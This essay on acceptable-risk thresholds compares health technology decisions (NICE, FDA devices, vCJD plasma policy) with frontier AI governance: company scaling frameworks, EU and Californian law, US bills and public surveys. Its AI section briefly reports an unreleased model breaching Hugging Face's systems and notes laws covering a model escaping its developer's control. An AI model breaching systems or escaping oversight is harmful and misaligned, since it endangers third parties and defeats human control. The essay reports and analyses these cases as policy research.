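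That last result has two possible explanations. A 1% chance of cancer may be enough to make a colonoscopy worthwhile, so that raising it to 10% doesn't change the decision, or respondents may have reacted to the word "cancer" and ignored the number. A yes-or-no question cannot distinguish between these explanations. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* (Hollinghurst, Banks and colleagues, 2016), the same group tried to measure the strength of people's preferences by asking how much they would pay for a test as well as whether they would have it.

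Neither question made respondents consider who else might need the scanner. Participants in NICE's 2025 dialogue on severe disease became less generous when they learned that other patients would go without, and the survey's respondents might too. The survey is good evidence that patients at a 1% or 2% risk would like an urgent test, but weaker evidence that the NHS should give them one ahead of everyone else in the queue.

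### A rare infection in donated blood

Blood services have had to set limits on risks that people fear far more than their frequency would justify. In the 1970s and 1980s, contaminated blood and blood products infected thousands of people with HIV and hepatitis C. Services responded with a policy of "zero risk" and "safety at any cost", according to Canadian Blood Services' *Improving blood safety through a risk-informed approach to complex decision-making* (2023). They could not sustain this policy because no transfusion is completely safe, and each further precaution costs more and prevents fewer infections.

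The Alliance of Blood Operators, an international network of blood services, developed a replacement after a 2010 conference in Toronto and published it in 2015. Its Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework has six stages: preparation, problem formulation, participation strategy, assessments, evaluation and decision. Early in the process, the blood service plans whom to consult. The assessments cover the estimated infection risk, health economics, practical consequences and social concerns. The UK's Infected Blood Inquiry, which investigated the contamination, describes the framework as the internationally recognised one for such decisions.

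Britain used the framework to reconsider its precautions against variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease that people caught by eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease". Four people are known to have caught the infection from blood transfusions, all from red cells that had not gone through a filtering step the blood services introduced in 1999. No known case came from plasma, the liquid part of blood. But since 2004 the NHS had imported plasma for children, and later for everyone born after 1995, on the grounds that their food had never exposed them to the disease. It also imported plasma for patients with a rare clotting disorder who need a great deal of it.

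The decision fell to SaBTO, an independent committee that advises ministers on the safety of blood, tissues and organs. It is not an HTA body, but it borrowed HTA's methods. SaBTO's *Paediatric Components Working Group* (2019) compared the existing policy with using British plasma for everyone from 2020 onwards:

| Effect over 50 years | Best estimate | Pessimistic end of the range |
|---|---|---|
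| Extra deaths from vCJD | 1.3 | 15 |
| QALYs lost | 16.8 | 166 |
| Money saved | £520 million | £520 million |
| Money saved per QALY lost | £31 million | £3 million |

The best estimate is that using British plasma would cause one extra death from vCJD for every 5.2 million units. Importing plasma instead would save 17 QALYs and cost £520 million. The government estimates that the NHS spends £15,000 to produce a QALY, so the same money could produce about 35,000 QALYs elsewhere. Justifying the imports would require valuing health lost to vCJD about 2,000 times as highly as health lost to other causes, or 200 times on the pessimistic estimate.

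That gap made the decision much easier. The estimates of extra deaths, which came from a deliberately cautious model, ranged from almost none to 15, but the decision would have been the same anywhere in that range. NICE's committee did not have this advantage when it assessed Enhertu.

SaBTO also acknowledged that people find a risk less acceptable when it is involuntary, falls unequally or harms identifiable victims, and that the risk of vCJD from a transfusion can have all three features. It added that the public might blame the government for the disease in the first place and trust it less as a result. It did not quantify these considerations, so readers cannot see how much weight they received. For lay readers, it compared the transfusion risk with a 250-mile drive, which carries a 1 in 1 million risk of death. That is about five times the risk from a unit of plasma. But people choose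 to drive, so the comparison leaves out the lack of choice that SaBTO said makes transfusion risks harder to accept.

The consultation reached patient groups, hospitals and companies, but not the general public, and it began after the working group had drafted its recommendations. Hospital laboratories strongly supported the change. They described terminally ill children who waited up to four hours for platelets that met a similar vCJD rule, and a case in which treating one patient would have used up the national stock of an imported product. Patient groups generally understood the reasons but objected to the timing, because the Infected Blood Inquiry was still under way. Some said they could not support any increase in risk to the people they represented, though some of those people reportedly favoured the change. Members of the haemophilia community disliked the use of QALYs because it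 felt to them like putting a figure on the value of life.

SaBTO improved its explanatory documents in response, and stressed that doctors could still prescribe imported products where clinical guidelines called for them. It nevertheless recommended dropping both the plasma and the platelet rules. By September 2019 NHSBT, the blood service for England, was preparing to use British plasma for all patients, as it told hospitals in *Changes to plasma in the UK* (2019).

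Experience has so far supported the decision. *Heterogeneous transfusion risk linked to variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* (Rontard, Mikol and colleagues, 2026) reports no new cases anywhere since 2016. It also warns that silent infections in Britain could be 100 times as common as the disease, and the infection can take decades to cause symptoms. SaBTO had recommended repeating the analysis if cases began to appear. That would protect later patients, but not people who had already received infected plasma.

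### Why these limits were possible

In all of these decisions, the benefit was reasonably well understood. A trial had measured how much weight the Maestro's users lost, doctors know why finding a cancer early helps, and plasma saves the lives of bleeding patients. This made it possible to ask how much risk the benefit was worth. A maximum acceptable risk has no meaning without a stated benefit, so anyone designing a survey about AI would have to decide which benefits to state.

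Most of these risks could also be measured, at least eventually. Doctors' records link symptoms to later diagnoses of cancer. For vCJD, Britain traces the donors and recipients connected to each case, and the forecasts fell as years passed without new cases. In 2013 the government's model predicted about 45 cases from future plasma transfusions. By 2018 its successor predicted about three under the existing policy. The first forecast was much too high, but it erred on the side of caution and left time to correct it. The exception was the risk of death from the Maestro, which the trial could not have measured, so the FDA had to rely more on judgement.

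Most of the people at risk also stood to benefit. This is clearest for the implant, since a patient can read about the risks and refuse the operation. Someone with a 2% chance of cancer did not choose the 3% level, and may wait longer so that patients at higher risk can go first. A patient who is bleeding heavily has even less say over where the plasma comes from, and much of the money saved by using British plasma goes to treat other people. But that patient does need the plasma, whereas an AI model could contribute to the death of someone who never used it.

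Consent also explains why the FDA could give patients' preferences a larger role than NICE or SaBTO did. The FDA only had to find that some informed patients would accept the implant's risks, since anyone else could refuse it. NICE and SaBTO each had to set one rule for people who disagreed, and a committee chose it.

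## Who decides how much frontier AI risk is acceptable, and what does the public say?

As of December 2026, the company that builds a frontier AI model decides how much risk from it is acceptable. There is no equivalent of the NICE and SaBTO committees, which set one rule for people who disagree. European and Californian laws require the largest developers to explain how they decide, and the European Commission can intervene if it finds a model too dangerous, but neither law sets a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. In surveys, most people say they want the risk to be far lower than experts estimate it is.

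### How two companies decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three AI abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could produce a biological threat from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help.

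OpenAI measures this help against the tools people had in 2021, so a model does not look harmless merely because rival models offer the same help. But OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

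Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs them during development. The framework describes evidence that would count, such as how much effort testers need to get around a model's refusals, but it sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, but the board can reverse his decision.

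The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by those systems could be catastrophic, and the fourth covers systems that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. For the simpler weapons, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not put a number on "significantly".

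Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now presents the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them alone. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if the careful ones stop, the least careful will set the pace of development. That may be true, but any developer can make the same argument, and none will stop if they all accept it.

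Anthropic has added some checks on its use of this argument. It must say publicly when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, must both approve. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that the company can now signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. That is more candid than most corporate disclosures, but it means the company could go ahead despite a risk it had called unacceptable.

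| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of most concern | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence |
| What the thresholds describe | Capabilities | Capabilities, and how heavily people rely on the system |
| Test for going ahead | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Company explains whether the benefits justify the risk |
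| Who makes the final decision | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff |
| Further check | Board can reverse the decision | Board and Trust must approve if competitors' risks are a major reason |

Anthropic's test is closer to what a NICE committee does, because it weighs benefits as well as harms. The company publishes its reasoning every three to six months in a Risk Report, with some redactions. It must bring in an outside reviewer if the report covers its most capable models and has significant redactions, or if the Trust asks for a review. But the people weighing the benefits work for the company that would profit from them, whereas NICE's committee members do not work for the drug's manufacturer.

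The companies can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, while NICE kept the same threshold range for more than two decades. Frequent revision is reasonable when the science is this young. According to the version history, Anthropic (2026) was finding it harder in February to rule out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold, and had to rely on more subjective assessments than it would like. The problem is that the same two executives judge a model's risk and propose changes to the thresholds, although the board must approve the changes. A NICE committee can be generous when it judges a drug, but it has no power to change the threshold.

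Anthropic does not defend this arrangement as ideal. It thinks third parties should decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough, probably through regulation that countries try to harmonise.

### When a model reached the highest threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another of its unreleased models had already breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must at this point halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model.

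OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Many other projects involving Astra or cyberattacks were to stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

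The threshold had a real and presumably expensive effect, which is evidence that such frameworks are more than public relations. But OpenAI chose which work to stop and which safeguards would allow it to resume. In 2025 it had said that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. That update was still under way when Astra came close to the threshold, so the company was settling the rules for a Critical model with a particular model already in mind.

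The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies disbanding it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Either way, a company can reorganise its own assessors whenever it likes, whereas the academics who checked the evidence on Enhertu did not work for the drug's maker.

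Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument like those nuclear operators make. OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. A safety case would improve the assessment of risk, but somebody would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

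### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter sets its own limit on acceptable risk, but the Code prescribes the form of that limit. The company must define its criteria in advance, including measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. It must also justify the criteria and leave a safety margin, and it may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

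In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI promises not to release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it does not express those levels as a probability of harm. The framework's tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks repeat the High and Critical thresholds of OpenAI's voluntary framework almost word for word. In these two areas, the company meets its European obligations with limits it had already chosen for itself.

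In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary framework because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. The Code now requires OpenAI to address harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, although OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has not yet set any tiers. OpenAI must also record why it considers each model's risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail, which gives a regulator something specific to challenge.

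Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able, under the AI Act, to demand documents from a company, test a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and require the company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes it the strongest outside check on the companies' judgement. British nuclear inspectors can compare an operator's estimate with published limits on the risk of death. The AI Act, however, gives the Commission no such figures, so if it rejects a company's criteria, it will have to make its own value judgement.

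California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as those in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

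These figures set how severe an event must be for the law to apply, but not how likely it may be, so they don't limit acceptable risk. The American guidance on aircraft specifies both, pairing multiple deaths with a frequency of about one in a billion flight-hours. Large developers in California must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. Two companies could both comply even if one tolerated a 1 in 100 chance of such an event each year and the other only 1 in a million.

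### What the US government might decide

The US federal government has no binding limit either. In late September 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in Washington, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. A few weeks earlier, according to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), President Trump had threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow AI development. A company that delayed a model because it found the risk unacceptable might therefore have had to fear government action as well as its competitors.

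OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they will fund, to coordinate pre-release safety tests and incident reports. They say they have modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that the stockbrokers' body works only because a government agency supervises it, and the AI version has no such supervisor.

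Three proposals in Congress would give the government a larger role, although none was law in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released, as governments already do for medicines. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Any of these bills would move part of the decision from companies to a public body, which would then need to decide how much danger is acceptable.

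Some executives openly acknowledge the trade-off they are making. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI and for people's freedom to use it. Most people accept some version of this trade-off when they drive cars or take medicines with side effects. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to decide how many bad things to accept, and that most people would refuse his trade-off if they had a say.

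### What Australians say they would accept

The most detailed evidence on that point comes from Australia. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) put questions to 933 Australians, and its technical report dates from November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, gives the main results:

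| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% |
| Would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% |
| Would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half |
| Trust technology companies to make AI safe | 23% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 74% |
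| Want government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation | 72% |

A majority would support even a 50-year delay. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the university, uses the results to argue for AI-specific laws, which Australia's Productivity Commission has advised should be a last resort. The survey leaves little doubt that Australians want caution, but how much is less clear because the first three answers imply very different limits.

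The question about climate change and longer life is the one most like the FDA's studies of obesity devices, because respondents were given a benefit and a risk and asked whether they would accept both. If half of them refused a 1% risk and the rest would have accepted it, then 1% is roughly the maximum acceptable risk for those benefits. Few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, yet on the same assumption, at least 44% of the sample (94% plus 50%, minus 100%) both wanted AI to be as safe as aviation and would have accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe.

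These people are not necessarily confused. The aviation question, at least as Noetel reports it, did not offer a benefit, and a person can reasonably want a very safe product but still be willing to gamble for an enormous prize. But some respondents may have treated 1% as just "a small chance", as can happen in surveys of patients. A survey on AI could test for this by offering some people a 1% risk and others a 0.1% risk. If the same proportion refused in both groups, a regulator could learn very little from the 1% figure.

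The answer about a delay does not establish how much risk people would accept. Someone who would wait ten years to reduce a risk from 5% to 0.5% prefers the smaller risk but may still find 0.5% unacceptable. If advanced AI would produce new medicines, a delay would also mean that some people who are ill now die before getting them. Support for a delay might fall if respondents had to think about those people, as support for favouring severe disease did in NICE's 2025 dialogue. It might also hold up, because the question offered such a large reduction in risk.

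### Where "4,000 times" comes from

Noetel's headline figure of 4,000 compares the danger from AI with the record of commercial aviation, which he puts at a 1 in 30 million chance of death per flight and about 150 deaths a year. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,600 a day, which he pictures as five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day. The 600,000 is an expected number of deaths, meaning the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. AI is not actually killing anywhere near that many people.

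His article puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12% but leaves out how many people would die. Over 75 years, 600,000 deaths a year come to 45 million. For a 2% chance of catastrophe to produce that many expected deaths, the catastrophe would have to kill 2.25 billion people on average (45 million ÷ 0.02), more than a quarter of humanity.

The range of 2% to 12% matches the results of a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and asked about extinction separately. "Superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of extinction from AI at 0.38%. AI experts said 12% and 3%. Suppose that the world has 8 billion people and that any catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of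 them:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from extinction | 0.38% × 8 billion = 30 million | 3% × 8 billion = 240 million |
| Expected deaths from a lesser catastrophe | 1.75% × 800 million = 14 million | 9% × 800 million = 72 million |
| Total by 2100 | 44 million | 312 million |
| Per year, over 75 years | 590,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of 150 aviation deaths | 3,900 | 28,000 |

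These results are close to the article's figures of 4,000 for the forecasters and 30,000 for AI experts, so Noetel probably did something similar.

The calculation depends on forecasts that are judgements about an unprecedented event, made before most of today's models existed, and the two groups' figures differ by a factor of seven. It also depends on the assumed death toll. Extinction accounts for about two-thirds of the superforecasters' expected deaths, and if every catastrophe killed exactly 10% of humanity, the multiple would fall from about 3,900 to 1,500. But a catastrophe short of extinction could also kill far more than 10%, which would raise the multiple.

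The method also assumes that the deaths are spread evenly over 75 years. If all the danger fell within the next 20 years, the annual figure for that period would be almost four times as high. It treats a small chance of billions of deaths as equivalent to a steady 590,000 deaths a year, although many people would consider the first much worse because humanity might not recover. Finally, nearly all of the 150 people who die in air accidents chose to fly, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people who had never used AI.

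The same forecast looks less extreme when judged by a nuclear safety standard. Among 8 billion people, 590,000 deaths a year is an annual risk of about 1 in 13,500 for each person, just below the 1 in 10,000 above which British nuclear inspectors call a risk to the public unacceptable. The AI experts' estimate, about 1 in 1,900, is well above that level. But the inspectors' thresholds are for the risk to one person from a nuclear site, so they are a poor standard for an accident that could kill everyone at once.

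The size of the gap depends heavily on which comparison is used, but under all of these assumptions, the forecasts imply far more danger than passengers accept from airlines. 94% of respondents said they wanted AI to be at least as safe as airlines.

### American polls

American polls from 2026 also show strong support for caution. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Austin cites, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". A Wall Street Journal poll found that 57% wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards.

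Majorities in both countries would give up some speed for safety, with 80% of Australians backing a delay and 63% of Americans backing a pause. The gap may not mean that Australians are more cautious, because the questions differed. In the Australian question, the delay would cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold, while in the American one, as Austin describes it, the pause would only allow time for safeguards. The American question also covered the construction of data centres, which people may oppose for other reasons. The American results do not help in choosing between a limit of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in a million, because those questions did not mention a level of risk.

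### What happens when people discuss AI

Members of the public have also met to discuss AI at length. The largest of three such events was a deliberative poll that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta in October 2023. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a survey, discusses the subject in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. In this one, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. For instance, they were generally willing to let chatbots use what they remember from past conversations if users knew about it.

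In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data recruited 11 members of the public to follow the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the events around it. The participants called for a global AI governance body that included citizens, and for a continuing national conversation. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, 60 randomly chosen Belgians met over three weekends and drew up broad messages about how Europe should develop and regulate AI.

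None of these three groups produced a numerical limit on risk, but their organisers had not asked for one, so the results do not show whether a citizens' panel could agree on a number. The participants in NICE's dialogue did not agree on severity weights even though they had existing ones to react to, and an AI panel would have no figure to start from.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) offers some evidence on how discussion changes opinions about catastrophe specifically. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a book event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for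 another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys before and after the event.

Beforehand, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 40% to 60%, assuming that the companies carried on largely unimpeded. Afterwards, the median was 60% to 80%. The average rose by less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people did not change their answer. This audience was unusual, since the median answer was 5% when a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question without the assumption about the companies.

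People who had heard little about the subject before changed their views the most. Of these 15 newcomers, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and they also became more confident in their answers. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion about experts, but the pattern among newcomers is fairly strong.

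The Harvard event was a talk by an advocate followed by an interview, which is very different from a citizens' panel. It also measured how large people thought the risk was, not how much risk they would accept. In NICE's dialogue, people changed their minds after learning an undisputed fact, that new drugs displace other care. The Harvard audience heard one side of a dispute among experts, and many of the newcomers moved towards the speaker's view. A panel on AI risk would consist mostly of newcomers and could not avoid that dispute, so its answer might depend a good deal on who briefed it.

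## What would make a threshold legitimate to people who disagree with it?

Suppose one citizens' panel set the acceptable annual chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and another, which had heard different experts, set it at 1 in a million. Whichever figure a government adopted, many people would think it wrong and ask why they should accept it. Health systems face the same question when they refuse to pay for a drug. The most influential answer comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, who argued in the 1990s that people can have good reason to accept a decision they disagree with if the procedure behind it was fair. They called their account of a fair procedure "accountability for reasonableness".

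### Why the procedure has to carry the weight

Daniels (2000) recounts in *Accountability for reasonableness* that several countries first tried to agree on principles for rationing health care. Their national commissions wrote down rules, but critics found them too general and unclear to use. Daniels thinks reasonable people are likely to go on disagreeing about such principles, including how much priority to give the worst off and whether to add up small benefits to many people.

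Suppose a health service can afford only one of two programmes. The first gives 1,000 people with mild arthritis 0.1 QALYs each, or 100 in total. The second gives ten people with a fatal disease 8 QALYs each, or 80 in total. Even if they agree on every fact, someone who wants the most health for the money will choose the first, and someone who thinks the dying have a stronger claim will choose the second.

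Daniels and Sabin therefore ask when a patient who wanted the other programme would have sufficient reason to accept the decision as fair. They answer that the decision must come from a process that meets four conditions.

A process can make a result fair in more than one way. A criminal trial aims at a correct verdict and can miss it even when conducted fairly, whereas a lottery has no correct winner, so any result of a fair lottery is fair. Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, criticizes Daniels for being unclear about what makes the results of his process fair, and suggests that "constrained pure procedural justice" describes it best. Roughly, this means that any result of a fair process is fair if it falls within certain limits. A risk threshold seems to fit that description. Nobody can discover the correct level of acceptable risk, but a 1 in 10 annual chance of catastrophe would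 be unacceptable however carefully a committee had chosen it.

### The four conditions in health care

Publicity requires decision-makers to disclose their decisions and the reasons for them. NICE did this for Enhertu when it published its committee's reasons for preferring one survival curve to another. Daniels states the requirement strictly: "There must be no secrets where justice is involved". NICE does not fully meet that standard, because it withholds the exact cost per QALY to keep companies' discounts confidential.

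Relevance limits the grounds for a decision to those that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can justify to one another, would accept as bearing on how to meet a population's health needs. NICE's treatment of economic productivity shows how hard this can be to judge. In 1999 its committees could consider whether a drug helped people to work. *NICE and Fair?* (Charlton, 2019) reports that NICE did not normally allow this by 2004 and later excluded it. A taxpayer might well think productivity relevant, but a pensioner whose treatment ranked lower because of it might not.

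Appeal requires a way to challenge decisions and revise them in light of new evidence or arguments. The makers of two Alzheimer's drugs used NICE's appeal process in 2026 to get a fresh hearing.

Enforcement means that something ensures the other three conditions are met. A private American insurer might publish its reasons for refusing treatments, then stop when this no longer helped its reputation. A regulator could require it to continue.

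HTA bodies had good reason to adopt this approach. Schlander (2020) argues in *HTA Agencies Need Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes* that these bodies need a fair process because people in pluralistic societies make conflicting claims, and because cost-effectiveness takes no account of who gets the benefits. In *Accountability for reasonableness: an update*, Daniels and Sabin (2008) list Canada, New Zealand, Sweden and the UK among the countries whose health systems were explicitly applying their framework. NICE endorsed it in its 2008 guidelines on social value judgements, and added the substantive principle that committees should judge treatments mainly by their cost-effectiveness. *Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes for Health Benefit Package Design*, a practical guide for HTA bodies, turns similar ideas into four elements (stakeholder involvement, evidence-based evaluation,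 transparency and appeal) but does not include enforcement among them.

It also faded from NICE's own principles. Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles of the UK's National Institute*, compared the 2008 guidelines with the document that replaced them in 2020. The share of the text about procedure had risen from 15% to 45%, but the passages on ensuring that NICE followed its principles were gone. The new document referred to a "different" threshold for treatments for very rare diseases but gave no figure, and it omitted the higher threshold then in force for end-of-life drugs. NICE was explaining more about how it made decisions and less about the values behind them. Charlton concludes that NICE no longer met its own definition of a just decision-maker.

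### Who counts as fair-minded?

The relevance condition depends on what fair-minded people would accept, and Daniels and Sabin say little about who those people are. The philosopher Alex Friedman raised this objection in 2008, and *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* (Heinrichs, 2023) summarises his argument. A committee could reasonably think that every life matters equally, or every year of life, or everyone's chance of a full lifespan, and whether it should consider patients' ages depends on which view it holds. Even people who agree on which reasons to consider may disagree just as deeply about how much weight to give each one. They may also disagree about who is being reasonable. Someone who believes that all human life is sacred will think it unreasonable to leave that out, and others will think it unreasonable to insist on it.

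Daniels's partial reply is that nobody needs to settle these questions in advance. Committees give reasons in real cases, other people challenge them, and over time a society learns which reasons it can accept. This seems right about clearly unacceptable reasons, since a committee that had to explain itself in public could hardly refuse a treatment because it disliked the patients.

The reply works less well for weights. Participants in NICE's 2025 dialogue found the severity weights arbitrary but could not suggest better ones, even after deliberating. Exchanging reasons can narrow the range of acceptable thresholds, but may not narrow it to a single figure. If it doesn't, someone has to choose a figure within the range, and the choice will be partly arbitrary.

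### Can procedure replace principles?

Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, argues that the relevance condition is too permissive because it cannot exclude cost-effectiveness, which is plainly relevant to getting value for money. But a committee that relies heavily on cost-effectiveness will sometimes let small benefits to many people outweigh the lives of a few, as in the choice between arthritis and the fatal disease. Following the philosopher John Rawls, Badano objects that this treats a population as if it were one person. Someone might sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, but the ten dying patients get nothing in return when 1,000 other people have less joint pain.

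His other complaint is about pressure from interest groups. A committee with a long list of considerations and no rule for weighing them has to rely on intuition, which it cannot fully explain. If it gives in to a lobby, outsiders may be unable to tell.

His example is Herceptin, a breast cancer drug. In 2005 local NHS bodies came under pressure to provide it for early-stage cancer, before NICE had appraised it and before the European regulator had the information it needed to judge whether this use was safe. Newspapers campaigned for the drug and patients marched on Downing Street. The health secretary met staff from one local body that had refused to pay for the drug before it was licensed, and the body then changed its decision. A rule of publicity would have helped, since no official would want to publish a minister's request as the reason. But an official could still have said that the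 severity of the disease outweighed the uncertainty, and nobody could have proved that this was not the real reason.

Badano suggests replacing relevance with a stricter condition, "full acceptability", under which decision-makers would look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. Since any decision about scarce resources disappoints someone, in practice they would choose the option that is most acceptable to the person who likes it least. They would find it by comparing people's claims one pair at a time. A dying patient who would gain 8 QALYs has a much stronger claim than an arthritis patient who would gain 0.1. The health service would therefore treat the dying patients, however many arthritis patients there were, because it would never add claims together.

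This gives a definite answer, but it takes a side in the original disagreement. A person who prefers 100 QALYs to 80 is not obviously unreasonable, and could reply that a QALY should count the same whoever receives it. Badano leaves open how far the condition would have to allow adding up different people's claims, for instance when the larger group's claims are weaker but still serious.

His worry about hidden pressure is more convincing. A committee that must apply a weight fixed in advance is less able to give in to pressure than one that can choose how much weight to give severity. But fixed rules shift the pressure to whoever writes them. NICE's end-of-life premium was a fixed rule, and it followed a public outcry. Charlton's 2019 study found that rules like this one had gradually replaced committees' discretion, and that it was often hard to show that the reasons for them met the relevance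 condition.

### Published reasons and public control

An authority could meet all four conditions without letting the public decide anything. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026) note in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* that public participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy on Daniels's account. Lay members of a committee do not represent the public, because the public did not elect them and cannot vote them out. They are useful because they may raise reasons that experts would miss, but even this depends on how the committee is set up. Daniels cites research on two committees that dealt with new medical technologies, which found that the only lay member of the cardiac committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee.

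Hutton Ferris and Kniess would leave the last word to elected politicians where possible, rather than to citizens. When Oregon consulted the public in the late 1980s about what its Medicaid programme for people on low incomes should cover, participants ranked vasectomies above hip replacements. Politicians can lose office over a bad decision, have to weigh health against everything else a government does, and can build the support a policy needs to last.

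Britain's experience suggests that elections are not enough either. Voters gained the power to remove whoever sets the threshold when ministers took over from the NICE board, but those ministers have not fully explained the increase. People who lose out under a threshold need both an explanation and some power over whoever sets it, and so far they have had only one at a time.

### From rationing to algorithms

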